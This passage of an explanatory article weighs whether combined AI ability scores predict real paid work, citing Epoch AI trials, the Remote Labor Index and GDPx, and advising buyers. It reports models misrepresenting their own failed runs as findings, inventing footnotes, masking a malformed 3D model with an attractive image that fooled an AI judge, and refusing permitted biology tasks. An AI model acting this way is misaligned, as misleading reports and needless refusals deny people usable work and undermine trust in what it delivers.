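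Mitch Ashley, an analyst at the technology research firm Futurum Group, doubted that buyers would use AI IQ at all. He wasn't sure what anyone could learn from this kind of score. He said it will influence purchasing if buyers come to rely on it, but in his view no AI benchmark has really achieved that so far. Whether buyers should rely on it is a separate question, which depends on whether models with higher scores do better work.

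### Combined scores and real jobs

Two projects have tested AI models on work that people had been paid to do, but **neither tested AI IQ itself**. They can show only how well other measures of general ability, mainly Epoch AI's index (the ECI), match performance on real jobs.

In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks drawn from its own staff's work in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and roughly the information a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

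In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), each task had a rubric listing the requirements that an employee's work would have to meet. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to a model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65%.

That is less useful than it sounds, because the models may have met the easier requirements and missed the ones that mattered. In one experiment, Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the tested models. Fable 5.1, given many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style, produced a chart too cluttered to read easily. Hong and colleagues would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if a person had submitted it.

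The scores leave out one success. Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart on its first try, so the researchers removed that task from the evaluation. Epoch AI learned what it needed to know from that trial and now partly automates the task.

Claude Fable 5.2 beat GPT-6.2 Astra by 17 points in Hong's November round, but no model met the standard for employees on any task. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempts, and they had trouble picking out the most important findings.

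In both rounds, the ECI was a poor guide to the difference between the top two models:

| Round | Models | ECI | Average on Epoch AI's tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| October | GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 | 169 and 166 | 65% each |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 | Roughly tied | 65% and 82% |

In the more surprising October result, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 did equally well on the work, although Epoch AI calculated a 99% probability that Astra was more capable. The two findings are consistent because the probability concerns general ability across many benchmarks, but a buyer could easily have taken it to mean that Astra was almost certain to do better.

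The sample is too small for the exact gaps to mean much. With 11 tasks, a model that scores zero instead of 65% on one of them lowers its average by about six points. The index also matched performance better below the top models. Open-weight models, which generally have lower ECI scores, struggled in October even on the well-defined tasks that the leaders handled best.

### The Remote Labor Index

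The Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs built a much larger test from 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video, audio and data analysis. Each project includes the client's brief and files, along with a paid professional's finished work. Human evaluators compare the model's work with the professional's, and the model's score is the percentage of projects on which its work is at least as good.

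The best score was 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. The November 2026 results come from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and the Center for AI Safety published the earlier ones.

| Model | Projects at a professional standard |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 | About 21% |
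| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The ECI matches the models' order on freelance work quite well. In the autumn of 2026, GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 were tied at 169, and they are level on freelance work too. Fable 5.2 had 174 and is clearly ahead, with nearly twice as many acceptable projects, though nobody could have predicted the size of that gap from a five-point lead on the index.

AI IQ's launch scores rank the models correctly in the one comparison available. GPT-5.5, with an estimated IQ of 136, did better than Opus 4.6, with 129, but only by about five projects and with the benefit of a newer testing setup. The scores are less useful for predicting how much work a model can complete. GPT-5.5 finished about one project in 16, and most people would expect more from a freelancer with an IQ of 136. Many of the projects require design or video software, which none of AI IQ's launch benchmarks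 covered.

Which model ranks first can depend on which professional tasks are tested. On GDPx, the test of 206 tasks in specialised fields, Kan and colleagues found that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 19.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 16.4%, the reverse of their order on Epoch AI's tasks. Safety filters lowered some GDPx scores by stopping models from attempting the work. Google's Gemini 4 Neon did best in biology, probably because OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused more often. A refusal is weak evidence of a model's intelligence, but a biologist who needs the job done has to count it as a failure.

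### What a buyer can decide from one score

A single score is good enough for making a shortlist. The 18-point gap between GPT-5.5 and the best Chinese models at launch was a sound reason to try GPT-5.5 first on a difficult technical problem. People can also use the score to decide when to reconsider an old choice, such as when a new model scores much higher at the same price or a cheap one matches last year's favourite.

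The score isn't good enough for choosing among the leading models. Models a few points apart on the ECI showed anywhere from no difference in Epoch AI's tests to a twofold difference on freelance projects. The score also can't show whether a cheap model is reliable enough for a particular job. Buyers need to try the models on their own work.

A trial can be simple. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), the researcher Anson Ho describes spending 30 to 60 minutes on each of three tasks from his own job. When he asked ChatGPT's browser agent to copy an article into a publishing system, it transferred the main text correctly but made up the footnotes. Ho argues that ordinary benchmarks miss problems like this because their makers need tasks that software can grade quickly, which rules out much of the messiness of real work.

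Jobs the buyer has already completed make the best test, because there is a good result to compare with. Twenty jobs are enough to tell a model that succeeds 80% of the time from one that succeeds 40% of the time, but not to tell 70% from 65%, because a model with a long-run success rate of 65% will typically land within about 11 percentage points of that on 20 jobs.

People should do the grading. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and tuned it to agree with human evaluators on older models. On newer ones, it ranked the models in nearly the right order but passed far too many projects. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's, while people passed 6.3%. For one bathroom design, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture, which hid the fact that the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and malformed.

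The trial also gives the buyer a better measure of value than effective cost:

cost per accepted job = cost per attempt / share of attempts accepted

In the freelance tests, the budget per project was $50 for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, and $150 for Fable 5. If every attempt had used its whole budget, an accepted project would have cost $800 with GPT-5.5, $600 with Opus 4.8 and about $950 with Fable 5. Actual costs were lower because many attempts finished under budget, but these estimates illustrate how the most capable model can be the most expensive way to get a usable result. A full comparison would also include the wages of the people who check and repair the work.

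This effort makes sense for a company with a large bill or a lot to lose from mistakes. It probably doesn't for someone who pays a monthly subscription and asks a few questions a day. Mowshowitz similarly says that unless the work is going to grow, not having to think about models and settings is worth more than choosing exactly the right ones. Such a subscriber could pick any model near the top of Shea's chart and be fairly well served.
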